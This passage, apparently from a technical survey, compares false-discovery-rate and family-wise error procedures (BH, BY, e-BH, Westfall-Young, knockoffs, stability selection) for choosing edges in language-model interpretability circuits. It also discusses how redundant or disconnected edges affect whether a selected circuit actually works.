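All the correlations are positive and the tests are one-sided, so PRDS holds and the FDR of BH is at most 5%. Half of all samples give a list with almost no false edges, but about one in 43 gives a list in which at least 45% of the edges are false. In the last row, BH does worse than a fixed cut-off would, because its cut-off becomes more lenient as more null edges pass, which lets in still more until the cut-off settles at about 1.84 standard errors.

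A correlation of 0.5 between all pairs is higher than edges are likely to have, but much weaker correlation still makes the false discovery proportion vary more. In Sun's simulation, a root-mean-square correlation of 0.1 gave the proportion a standard deviation of about 60% of its average, compared with 13% for independent tests. If the average is 9%, a value of 14% would be within one standard deviation of it.

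Sun also created 1,000 data sets with the noise of real gene measurements, where the root-mean-square correlation was 0.28, and ran BH at q = 0.1. The false discovery proportion averaged 8.0%, below the 9% expected under independence, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points. On average, 1.5% of discoveries were false in the fifth of data sets with the fewest false discoveries, compared with 27% in the fifth with the most.

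A researcher with a single list can't observe F, but the p-values contain some information about it. If the noise in a sample is unusually spread out, the whole central peak of the test statistics is too wide. cashr, a method Sun helped to develop, fits the shape of this correlated noise. Inserting the fitted noise into the formula for the FDP gave estimates that correlated at 0.96 with the true proportions in the 1,000 data sets, although they tended to be too high. For a leukaemia study of 7,128 genes, BH at q = 0.1 makes 1,579 discoveries, an estimated 54% of them false. Like the empirical null, this method may count many small real effects as noise.

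Another option is to choose q so that a bad list is unlikely. For two-sided tests with jointly normal null statistics, Wei proved that

P(FDP ≥ x) ≤ eq/x

whatever the correlations and the number of tests. At q = 0.0092, the probability that half or more of the list is false is therefore at most 5%. BY's bound on the FDR, divided by one half, would only limit this probability to about 20% for GPT-2 small at the same q. Normality brings a clear improvement here, even though it did not help with the FDR itself.

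Adding prompts doesn't reduce this variation when the null hypothesis is an effect of exactly zero, because the correlation between edges stays the same. It does help with a minimum-effect test, because edges with effects well below δ end up so many standard errors short of it that even an extreme value of the common factor can't make them pass the cut-off.

### An application to biological neurons

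Neuroscientists face a similar choice between BH and BY when they infer connections from recordings of brain activity. In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) studied the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 individually mapped neurons. Their recordings covered 80 neurons or left–right pairs, giving 80 × 79 = 6,320 possible directed edges for each time delay.

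Their method trains a model on short windows of consecutive brain states. They use it to estimate how strongly each neuron's activity influences another neuron's activity a fixed time later, and they test whether each influence is zero. All 6,320 p-values come from the same trained model and the same overlapping windows. The researchers chose BY because they don't know how these p-values depend on each other.

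They compared BH and BY at levels of 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, found BY more conservative, and chose BY at 0.10. With 6,320 edges, the harmonic number is 9.3, so BY at 0.10 is identical to BH at 0.0107, and running BH at 0.01 would give nearly the same list. However, BY at 0.10 guarantees an FDR of at most 10% under any dependence, while BH at 0.01 guarantees at most 1% only under independence or PRDS.

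Kinger and colleagues dealt separately with dependence over time, using standard errors that allow for correlation between nearby time points. Overlapping windows produce similar measurements, and standard errors that ignore this would have overstated significance by a factor of three. BY would not have corrected this error, because it adjusts for dependence between edges and can't fix p-values that are already too small. Prompts that share a template cause the same problem for circuits in language models, and a researcher has to solve it before choosing between BH and BY.

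Kinger and colleagues justify the relatively lenient level of 0.10 partly because the work was exploratory and partly because they could check the results against independent maps of the worm's connections. The strengths they inferred at the shortest delay had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the anatomical wiring, compared with 0.11 for ordinary correlations between neurons. Circuit researchers rarely have such a map, but they can check any edge directly by patching it on new prompts.

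## Selection procedures that allow for dependence

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, but its p-value limits for GPT-2 small are about 11 times stricter than BH's. Other procedures avoid this correction by replacing the p-value with a different measure of evidence, or by using what is known about the correlation between tests.

### E-values and the e-BH rule

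An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payoff of a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a payoff of $1,000 is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proposed a version of BH for e-values, called e-BH:

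1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest, and write e(k) for the kth largest.
2. Find the largest k for which e(k) ≥ m/(kq).
3. Select the k edges with the largest e-values. If no k qualifies, select nothing.

For GPT-2 small at q = 0.05, an edge needs an e-value of about 1,625 to be selected as one of 400 edges, and about 650,000 to be selected on its own.

The proof that e-BH controls the FDR is short. If edge i is on a list of R edges, its e-value eᵢ is at least m/(Rq), so 1/R is at most qeᵢ/m. A null edge contributes 1/R to the false discovery proportion if it is on the list and 0 otherwise, so its contribution is at most qeᵢ/m. Its e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so its expected contribution is at most q/m. Adding up the m₀ null edges gives an FDR of at most qm₀/m. Expected values add regardless of dependence, so the proof needs no assumption about how the e-values are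 correlated.

To build an e-value for an edge, a researcher can use the betting method that *Certified Interventional Fidelity* applies to circuits. Let s be the edge's patching effect on one prompt, as a share of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, limited to values between −1 and 1. The null hypothesis is that the average share is at most δ. The e-value starts at 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

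1 + λ(s − δ)

The researcher chooses the size of the bet, λ, between 0 and 1/(1 + δ) before seeing the prompt's score. If the edge is null and the prompts are independent, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, and so does the product. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.9, the e-value of an edge with a share of 0.03 on every prompt grows by a factor of 1.018 per prompt and reaches 1,625 after 415 prompts. For a two-sided test, the researcher can average this product with a second one built from bets on negative effects, because the average of two e-values is always an e-value.

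*Certified Interventional Fidelity* clips patching scores at 0 instead of −1, which would bias a test of a single edge. If a null edge's share varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, replacing the negative values with 0 raises its average to 0.02, which is above δ.

Betting lets the researcher stop at any time and use the current product. With exact patching, the researcher could abandon edges that are losing money after 50 prompts and use the remaining runs on the others.

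The disadvantage is a loss of power. If a null edge's scores are symmetric around zero, as the sign-flip test also assumes, then a formula that Wang and Ramdas discuss gives the e-value

exp(λ Σs − λ² Σs² / 2)

where s is now the ordinary score in logits. Even with the best possible λ, which the researcher would have to guess in advance, the two-sided version reaches 1,625 only when the average score is about 4.0 standard errors from zero. That is also BY's cut-off for a list of 400, while BH's is 3.4. According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), the FDR of e-BH is often far below its target in practice. If the null distribution of an e-value is known, Wang and Ramdas can multiply the e-value by a boosting factor, which is commonly between 1.3 and 10 in simple settings.

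E-BH is also more flexible than BH. Selecting any list of edges controls the FDR if every edge on it has an e-value of at least m/(q × length of the list). A researcher could therefore require the selected edges to form a connected graph, an example from Wang and Ramdas. If the researcher uses the same scores to narrow down the candidates and then to test them, BH may no longer control the FDR, but e-BH still does if m remains the original number of candidates.

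### A fixed cut-off with a minimum list length

When valid p-values are available, a simple kind of e-value recovers much of the lost power. In *ARM*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it to find which of several data streams changed at a certain time. They choose a cut-off s in advance and give each test an e-value of 1/s if its p-value is at most s, and 0 otherwise.

e-BH then selects every edge with a p-value of at most s if at least sm/q edges meet that threshold, and nothing otherwise. On average, at most sm null edges meet it, and any list e-BH returns has at least sm/q edges, so the FDR is at most q.

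With s = 0.0006 and q = 0.05, the rule returns an empty list for GPT-2 small unless at least 390 edges pass. Each edge need only be 3.4 standard errors from zero, as with BH, but this rule is valid under any dependence. With s = 0.00006, 39 edges would be enough, but each would have to be 4.0 standard errors from zero. The rule comes close to giving the hand-chosen threshold a guarantee, as long as the threshold applies to p-values and the researcher chooses it before seeing the data.

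Peng and colleagues simulated 200 streams, of which 15 had changed, with a target FDR of 0.10. Both this rule and BY found all 15. The FDR was between 0.04 and 0.05 for this rule and about 0.02 for BY.

### A separate limit for each edge

When tests are independent, BH gives each null edge an expected contribution of q/m to the false discovery proportion. Under dependence, this contribution can be larger or smaller. In *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, Fithian and Lei (2020) calculate the expected contribution for each test and adjust that test's rejection threshold to bring the contribution as close to q/m as possible without exceeding it.

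The contribution also depends on the other edges' effects, which are unknown. If the test statistics are jointly normal with known correlations, Fithian and Lei can remove this obstacle. For edge i and every other edge j, they compute

zⱼ − ρᵢⱼ zᵢ

which is the part of zⱼ that is independent of zᵢ. They hold these remainders fixed, let zᵢ vary over its null distribution, reconstruct the other statistics each time, and rerun BH. For example, if two edges have statistics of 2 and 3 and a correlation of 0.5, the remainder for the second edge is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the first statistic had been −1, the second would have been 1.5. Averaging 1/R over the cases in which edge i makes the list, and counting the others as 0, gives its expected contribution.

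The version based on BY always selects at least as many edges as BY, and the version based on BH selects at least as many as BH under a slightly stronger form of PRDS. Under other kinds of dependence, the BH version may have to drop some selected edges at random to keep its guarantee. In Fithian and Lei's simulations, their methods performed about as well as BH.

For a circuit, the method would need the correlations between about 528 million pairs of edges. Its guarantee assumes the true correlations, but estimates from 1,000 prompts would each have an error of about 0.03. Fithian and Lei also outline a version for p-values that are each independent of all those outside a known neighbourhood. For an edge from a first-layer head to the query input of a last-layer head, a natural neighbourhood would be the 551 other edges that share its source or target. This may be too small, because edges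 that share neither can also be correlated.

The computation is feasible because it doesn't require running the model again. Trying 100 values of zᵢ for every edge in GPT-2 small would mean running BH about 3.2 million times.

### Flipping whole prompts at once

The Westfall-Young method takes the correlation directly from the data, without estimating it pair by pair. It controls the family-wise error rate (FWER). With stored patching scores, the version that Hemerik describes would work as follows:

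1. Compute the absolute test statistic of every edge.
2. Give each prompt a random sign, and multiply the scores of all edges on that prompt by it. Recompute the statistics and record the largest one.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and add the largest statistic from the original data to the record.
4. Select every edge whose original statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima.
5. Remove the selected edges, recompute the percentile from the rest, and continue until no more edges pass.

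Flipping the sign of every edge's score on a prompt preserves how the edges vary together, because the product of any two scores stays the same. If two edges score 0.9 and 0.6, flipping gives −0.9 and −0.6, and the product is still 0.54. A thousand perfectly correlated edges would therefore affect the maximum no more than a single edge would, whereas Bonferroni would correct for a thousand separate tests.

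The method assumes that flipping prompts leaves the joint distribution of the null edges' scores unchanged. This holds if the prompts are independent and the null scores are jointly symmetric around zero. The largest statistic among the null edges is then equally likely to take any rank among its flipped versions, so it exceeds their 95th percentile in at most 5% of samples. The actual threshold uses the maximum over all edges, which is at least as large as the maximum over null edges, so the threshold is at least as high as that percentile.

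Hemerik used the method to select 74 of the 4,088 bacterial genes, compared with 53 for Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) compares the Westfall–Young threshold with that of an oracle that knows the true null distribution, and finds the procedure asymptotically optimal.

Westfall-Young needs far fewer sign patterns than BH. With p-values from sign flips, BH needs about 650,000 patterns before it can return a single edge from GPT-2 small. Westfall-Young needs at least 20 at the 0.05 level, regardless of the number of edges, because it compares every edge with the same set of maxima. Using 1,000 patterns on 1,000 prompts takes about 32 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds.

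If prompts share templates, the researcher can flip all prompts from a template together. Fifteen templates give 32,768 patterns, which is plenty for this method, but its power would still be low. If the edges were independent, all 15 template averages would have the same sign for at least one edge in GPT-2 small in about 86% of patterns. A consistent effect across all templates would therefore not be enough to make an edge stand out.

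Hemerik also describes a less strict version that uses the kth-largest statistic instead of the largest and limits the probability of k or more false discoveries. With k = 21, a list of 400 edges would contain at most 20 null edges (5%), unless the sample was among the worst 5%. However, the researcher must choose k before knowing how long the list will be.

Like other tests of whether an effect is zero, these versions select nearly every edge when there are enough prompts. To require a minimum effect δ, the researcher can test for positive and negative effects separately, using half the error level for each. The test for positive effects subtracts δ from every score and checks whether the average is still positive. The test for negative effects reverses the signs of the original scores and then does the same.

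### Comparing variables with synthetic copies

Knockoffs handle dependence by giving every variable a synthetic copy with the same correlations. Researchers use the method to find which of many variables help predict a response. A variable is null if it adds no information about the response once all the other variables are known.

Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, state two requirements for the copies. Given the original variables, the copies must carry no further information about the response, and swapping any variable with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all variables and copies unchanged. The researcher then fits one model to the variables and their copies and computes, for example,

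W = |coefficient of the variable| − |coefficient of its copy|

For a null variable, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of variables with W ≤ −t therefore gives a cautious estimate of how many null variables have W ≥ t. The knockoff method finds the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every variable with W ≥ t.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, any nonempty list must contain at least 1/q variables, or ten at q = 0.1. Fischer and Sechidis simulated a problem with three relevant variables at q = 0.2, where the minimum is five, and the method selected nothing in 1,490 of 2,000 runs. Their own version can raise the level after seeing the data. In those 1,490 runs, it selected 3.3 variables on average, at an average level of 0.31. The copies are also random, so a second run on the same data can give a different list.

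### A knockoff study of sparse autoencoder features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to a language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study used one with 32,768 features for the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, to find which features help predict whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative. It kept the 512 features with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. At q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of them, with a threshold of 0.158 on W. By the formula above, at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less.

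The copies came from a normal distribution with the same means and nearly the same covariances as the features. But sparse features are zero on many inputs and positive on the rest. One selected feature was active on only 5.2% of sentences. A normal copy of such a feature is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so swapping the two would visibly change the data. The second requirement for knockoffs therefore fails, and it is unknown how much this changes the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar states in one place that the guarantee holds regardless of the underlying distribution, but it depends on the assumptions about the features, as the abstract correctly states.

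Selecting the most active features first does not bias the test, because it does not use the sentiment labels, but it changes the null hypothesis. A feature is now null if it adds no information about sentiment to the other 511 features, rather than to the other 32,767. It may therefore be selected only because it is correlated with one of the 32,256 features left out. The first step may also discard rarely active features that matter. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the active features carry information about sentiment and the other 75% do not, but some of the 75% may carry information that the test lacked the power to detect.

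The study also measures prediction instead of causal effect, a limitation that Enkhbayar acknowledges. The response variable was the sentence's label, not the model's output, so a selected feature may contain information that the model never uses.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why prediction is a poor guide to causal effect. Suppose two activations always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't change the output. More generally, the paper proves that observing natural activations doesn't determine the effect of moving them in a direction in which they never naturally vary.

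A procedure can control the false discovery rate for prediction and still select features with almost no causal effect. Guo and colleagues applied BH to feature importance tests in four combinations of model and autoencoder. The typical local effect of changing a selected feature was only 3% to 5% of what a regression on its activations implied. When they ablated single features, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed the probability of "Turkish", whereas removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. BH on patching scores avoids this gap between prediction and causal effect because each score measures the effect of an intervention.

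### Why a knockoff of an edge is hard to define

An edge has no natural synthetic copy. The obvious variable to copy is the vector the edge carries, but all edges leaving a component carry the same vector. If two variables are always equal, swapping the first with its copy must leave them equal, so the copy has to be identical to the original. The original and its copy are then interchangeable in the model, so the method cannot detect either edge.

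The null hypothesis would also be the wrong one. A transformer computes its logits entirely from the final residual stream, so once the vectors on the edges into the logits are known, earlier edges add no information about the output. The edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover head would therefore be null, even though patching it changes the answer.

A researcher could instead add an artificial component to the model and patch its edges too. This would work only if the artificial edge were interchangeable with any null edge it is paired with. But later components were trained on the outputs of real components. A random vector of the same size might affect them less than a null edge's output because they are insensitive to its direction, or more because they have never received such an input.

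### Edges that survive many settings

Stability selection repeats an analysis many times, usually on random subsamples of the data, and keeps the results that recur. Parekh adapted it for CIRCUS, which varies the pruning cut-offs of an attribution graph instead of subsampling the data.

Parekh pairs stricter node cut-offs with looser edge cut-offs, and vice versa, so that the consensus (the edges kept at every setting) isn't just the smallest graph. For example, keeping 60% of the influence of nodes and 99% of the influence of edges gives a graph with few nodes but many connections between them, while keeping 90% and 95% gives more nodes but fewer connections. Across nine such settings, the average Jaccard index between two graphs was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B, so two graphs of equal size would share about half their edges. The consensus was identical to one setting's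 graph for only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma and none of 20 in Llama. The extra computation took 5.5% of the time needed to build the original graph.

To test whether the consensus matters causally, Parekh copied the activations of its nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. Copying every node that appeared in any setting gave a shift of 34.2, so the consensus nodes achieved 57% of this ceiling. This result supports the choice of nodes more than the choice of edges. In a separate analysis, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the estimated effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

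Parekh states that the stability score has no formal FDR guarantee because the settings are fixed and, unlike random subsamples, not exchangeable. All settings also prune the same graph, which comes from a single prompt, so an edge that happens to have a strong influence on that prompt will survive most or all settings.

With suitable resampling, stability can be combined with e-BH. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) uses relaxed e-values, whose expected values need only sum to at most m across all null hypotheses. Suppose a researcher repeats circuit discovery on new samples of prompts and knows that null edges appear in at most 1% of runs on average. Dividing each edge's frequency by 0.01 gives a relaxed e-value, which is 100 for an edge that appears in every run. In GPT-2 small, e-BH at q = 0.05 would select such edges only if there were at least 6,499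 of them. To obtain a list of 400, the researcher would need to know that null edges appear in no more than about 0.06% of runs on average, which again requires a null distribution.

### Valid tests for a sequential search

ACDC tests each edge in a graph that depends on its earlier decisions, so ordinary p-values from its tests are not valid. Causal discovery has a similar problem. To infer causal relationships from observational data, the PC algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It then removes the edge between A and B if it finds them independent given some set of neighbouring variables.

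In *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the PC Algorithm*, Strobl, Spirtes and Visweswaran (2016) give each remaining edge a single p-value, the largest from its independence tests. If the tests between A and B give p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, the edge gets 0.04. An edge is truly absent if at least one of the tested independence statements is true. The p-value for that statement is valid, and the largest p-value is at least as large, so it is valid too. Strobl and colleagues then apply BY because the edges' p-values depend on each other.

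The argument requires the search to run the test whose null hypothesis is true. If the algorithm has already removed another edge by mistake, it may never try the right set of neighbours, and the largest p-value may be too small. Strobl and colleagues first assume that the tests never miss a real dependence, then modify the algorithm to limit the effect of missed dependences.

For circuits, a researcher could choose a family of graphs in advance, such as the full model and 19 subgraphs, and test every edge in all 20. The researcher would then use the largest of an edge's 20 p-values to test whether the edge matters in every graph, and the smallest, multiplied by 20, to test whether it matters in at least one.

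These tests give different results when edges are redundant. In Conmy and colleagues' toy model, either of two heads is enough to produce the output, so each head's edge matters only when the other is missing. Requiring an effect in every graph would drop both edges and leave a circuit that doesn't work. Requiring an effect in at least one graph would keep both, provided that for each edge the family includes a graph without the other.

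Peng and colleagues show how to avoid multiplying by 20. When they tested each of 20 streams at a change point estimated from the same data, the family-wise error rate was 89%, against a target of 10%. ARM instead takes each stream's largest statistic over all candidate change points and compares it with the null distribution of that maximum, which kept the error rate between 8% and 10%. For edges, the researcher could take the largest statistic across the 20 graphs and flip whole prompts in all the graphs at once. This would require 20 sets of patching runs.

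### Comparing the procedures

The costs in this table assume that the researcher has already stored the scores, except where the procedure requires new runs of the model.

| Procedure | Main assumption | What it controls | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-BH | Valid e-values; any dependence between edges | FDR | One product per edge, then a sort |
| e-BH with a fixed p-value cut-off | Valid p-values and a cut-off chosen in advance; any dependence | FDR | A count of the edges that pass |
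| Conditional calibration | Known dependence, such as jointly normal statistics with known correlations | FDR | About 100 runs of BH per edge |
| Westfall-Young | Flipping whole prompts doesn't change the joint distribution of null scores | FWER, or the probability of k or more false edges | About 1,000 sign patterns |
| Knockoffs | Copies that are interchangeable with the original variables | FDR for prediction, not for causal effect | A covariance matrix and a model with twice as many variables |
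| CIRCUS | No assumption that would give a guarantee | No error rate | 5.5% more than one attribution graph |
| Largest p-value over several graphs, then BY | Valid p-values and graphs chosen in advance; any dependence | FDR for edges that matter in every graph | One set of patching runs per graph |

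## From a list of significant edges to a working circuit

BH tests each edge separately, and the false discovery rate is based on errors in individual edges. But researchers use a circuit to explain a whole behaviour, so its edges must also work together. A list with no false edges can still fail to do the task, because controlling the false discovery rate does not limit how many important edges are missing. For example, an empty list has a false discovery proportion of zero.

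### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for indirect object identification by three criteria. Let F be the mean logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit and K any set of the circuit's components.

- The circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M).
- It is complete if F(C without K) is close to F(M without K) for every K, so that the circuit and the model respond to damage in the same way.
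- It is minimal if, for every component v, there is some K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's F a great deal.

Completeness and minimality are hard to check because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K.

A completeness test can reveal a problem that a faithfulness test misses. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever at least one of two paths, A and B, carries a signal. When both do, a circuit with only path A also outputs 1, so it is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes A from both the model and the circuit, the model still outputs 1 through B while the circuit outputs 0, so the circuit is incomplete.

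Controlling the false discovery rate helps mainly with minimality, because it limits the number of needless edges. But a test that removes one edge at a time uses a different criterion from Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality. Suppose paths A and B can each replace the other. Under their definition, a minimal circuit can contain both, because B matters once A is gone. The single-edge test would keep neither, because the remaining path makes up for each removal.

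### Why single removals miss redundant edges

Suppose the same two paths enter a component T through the edges A→T and B→T, each of which carries 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either edge alone leaves T's output at 1, but patching both reduces it to 0 and destroys the behaviour.

Both edges have a score of exactly zero on every prompt, so BH omits them at any value of q, however many prompts are used. The null hypothesis is true for each edge, so omitting them is not a statistical error.

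*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this structure an OR gate and argues that standard methods often detect only part of it. It describes circuits as combinations of OR, AND and ADDER gates, and combines two kinds of patching to find them. Noising, the method behind the edge scores so far, puts a corrupted value into the clean run, while denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run. The LessWrong post *comparing across possible worlds* treats noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient.

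The table shows how much T's output changes when a researcher patches only one of its two edges.

| Gate | T's output | Change from noising | Change from denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 if both inputs are 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 if either input is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | Sum of the inputs | 1 | 1 |

A researcher could therefore test each edge both ways and give BH twice the smaller of the two p-values. The doubled value is a valid p-value for the null hypothesis that the edge has no mean effect in either direction, regardless of how the two tests depend on each other. Testing both ways requires about twice as many patching runs.

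Testing each edge by both noising and denoising still misses some edges. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both 1, or if C and D are both 1. Noising A has no effect because C and D are enough. Denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted. The same is true of B, C and D, so all four edges score zero in both tests.

Patching A and C together would reveal the effect, but testing every pair of edges in GPT-2 small would take about 16,000 times as many runs as testing each edge singly. A pair would also need an effect about 6.5 standard errors from zero to be the only one selected at q = 0.05.

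If a backup compensates only partly, the scores shrink but don't fall to zero, and a minimum-effect test may exclude edges that have a large effect together. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who developed a method for finding backup components, conclude that some important components can be detected only when an intervention disables whatever normally makes them unnecessary.

### Significant edges that don't form a path

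A list of edges with real effects can also fail to connect the input to the output. Suppose patching the edge from head H to the logits changes the logit difference by 0.2. H gets its information from 40 earlier components, and patching any one of those 40 edges changes the logit difference by only 0.005. With a minimum effect of 0.01, BH can select the edge from H to the logits but is unlikely to select any of the edges into H. Without them, H receives only corrupted inputs when the circuit runs, so it produces its corrupted output and the selected edge contributes nothing.

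Disconnected edges were one reason Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC instead of EAP-IG. In their larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges recovered 79% to 99%. Across all five models, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to recover half of the full model's accuracy. Disconnected edges may not explain the whole gap, because ACDC also accounts for which edges it has already removed.

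Other methods choose edges jointly. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the usual greedy construction with integer linear programming, which finds the set of edges with the best total score under a list of constraints. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) optimise the circuit as a whole in *IBCircuit* because they think most earlier methods overlook how its parts depend on each other. Joint selection can produce better circuits, but it doesn't give each edge a p-value.

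Adding or removing edges after the BH test weakens its guarantee. A list of 400 edges with a false discovery proportion of 5% contains 20 null edges. If the researcher adds 50 edges to connect the circuit and all of them are null, the proportion rises to 70/450, or about 16%. Dropping disconnected edges can also raise the proportion, because the guarantee applies to the whole list and not to subsets of it. Marking the added edges separately would at least show readers which edges passed the test.

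Control of the family-wise error rate (FWER) is more robust to removing edges. If a list contains no false edges, neither does any part of it, so a researcher can drop disconnected edges without losing the guarantee, though adding untested edges still breaks it.

*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits*, presented at CVPR in 2026, aims to find small circuits that are sufficient on their own and necessary to the model's behaviour. According to its abstract, the method uses a single global threshold to select edges by their marginal contribution, and a statistical threshold based on a null hypothesis to control family-wise errors. It also represents edges in a way that preserves paths, which earlier pruning methods can cut.

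A method that aims for both statistical support and a working circuit has to handle conflicts between the two. Suppose a circuit needs 600 edges to do the task, but only 200 pass the family-wise threshold. The researcher can report a working circuit in which 400 edges lack statistical support, or only the 200 supported edges, which don't do the task. More prompts would help if the other 400 have modest individual effects, but not if they are redundant. Using BH instead of the family-wise threshold would usually reduce the number of unsupported edges.

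### Testing a finished circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents five tests for circuits that researchers have already found and applies them to six circuits from earlier work. Two are in models built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit follows from the program. The other four are in trained transformers.

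Three of the tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a given prompt. Shi and colleagues allow the circuit to win on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- Independence: after a researcher removes the circuit, the performance of the remaining edges should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
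- Minimality: the circuit should contain no edge that makes no more difference than a random one.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of a given token | passed | passed | passed |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction, two-layer model | failed | passed | passed |
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small | failed | failed | failed |
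| Comparing years, GPT-2 small | failed | failed | failed |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | failed | failed | passed |

The last result is doubtful because the main results list the documentation circuit as minimal, but an appendix says only the induction and Tracr circuits passed.

In the equivalence test, the circuit for indirect object identification did better than the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 3% to 10%. A circuit passes this test or the independence test unless the data contradict the ideal, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't study how often the tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

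The minimality test is the closest of the five to edge selection. For an edge e in circuit C, it uses

removal effect = average of |score of C − score of C without e|

where the average runs over prompts. To find out how large this effect is for an unnecessary edge, Shi and colleagues add a random path from input to output to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change. They repeat this 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 tasks and 1,000 times for the others. The null hypothesis is that the edge has a larger effect than more than 90% of these random edges.

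Rejecting this null hypothesis means that the edge is unnecessary, whereas a rejection when selecting edges with BH means that the edge is kept. Shi and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction across the circuit's edges, which limits the chance of wrongly calling any edge unnecessary but not the number of unnecessary edges that remain.

A circuit may therefore pass because the test has too little power. Suppose an edge in a 24-edge circuit has a larger effect than 88% of all possible random edges. With 1,000 random edges, its p-value would typically be about 0.02, well above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.002, so the test wouldn't flag it. With 10,000 random edges, the test would flag it. The p-value also accounts only for the random choice of edges, because the researchers measure every effect on one fixed set of prompts.

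Shi and colleagues suggest that their test could be used to set ACDC's threshold in a principled way. A researcher could also adapt it for BH by using the p-value formula from the sign-flip test, with random edges in place of random sign patterns. With 10,000 random edges, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, so BH at q = 0.05 could return a list as short as two edges from a circuit of 1,000. The adapted test would require different prompts from those used to find the circuit. It also assumes that a random added edge behaves like a null edge in the circuit.

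Single-edge tests can exaggerate how many edges a researcher can remove, because removing either of two redundant edges alone looks harmless. Shi and colleagues therefore also removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They could remove about half the edges from the year-comparison circuit and about 20% from the indirect object identification circuit with little change in faithfulness.

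The remaining two tests compare the circuit with random circuits made of paths from input to output. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of them. With 100 random circuits and a significance level of 0.05, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 to pass. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a random circuit that included each edge independently with probability 0.9 would contain all of a given 100-edge circuit only about three times in 100,000.

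The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the documentation circuit failed when they came from the whole model. For both GPT-2 tasks, replacing the circuit's values with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing the whole model's. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

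Other researchers use similar checks without controlling error rates for individual edges. *MechRL* (2026) checks whether a circuit contains the components that earlier researchers had identified, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random subgraph of the same size fails. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verification to find circuits with provable guarantees about their behaviour on every input in a continuous range. A false discovery rate instead concerns the edges selected using a sample of inputs.

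### Different edges can do the same work

A circuit that passes many of these checks may not be the only one that would. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 copying circuits from five Pythia models, covering five types of input. Each of four types used tokens from a different frequency range, from rare to common, and the fifth mixed tokens in proportion to how often they occur in the training data. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. Every circuit also outperformed 100 random circuits with the same number of edges.

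The circuits differed by frequency range, which could suggest that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. To check, the researchers started with the edges found for all five types of input and added the edges found for only one type. Depending on the model, this raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points on that type of input and by 10 to 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

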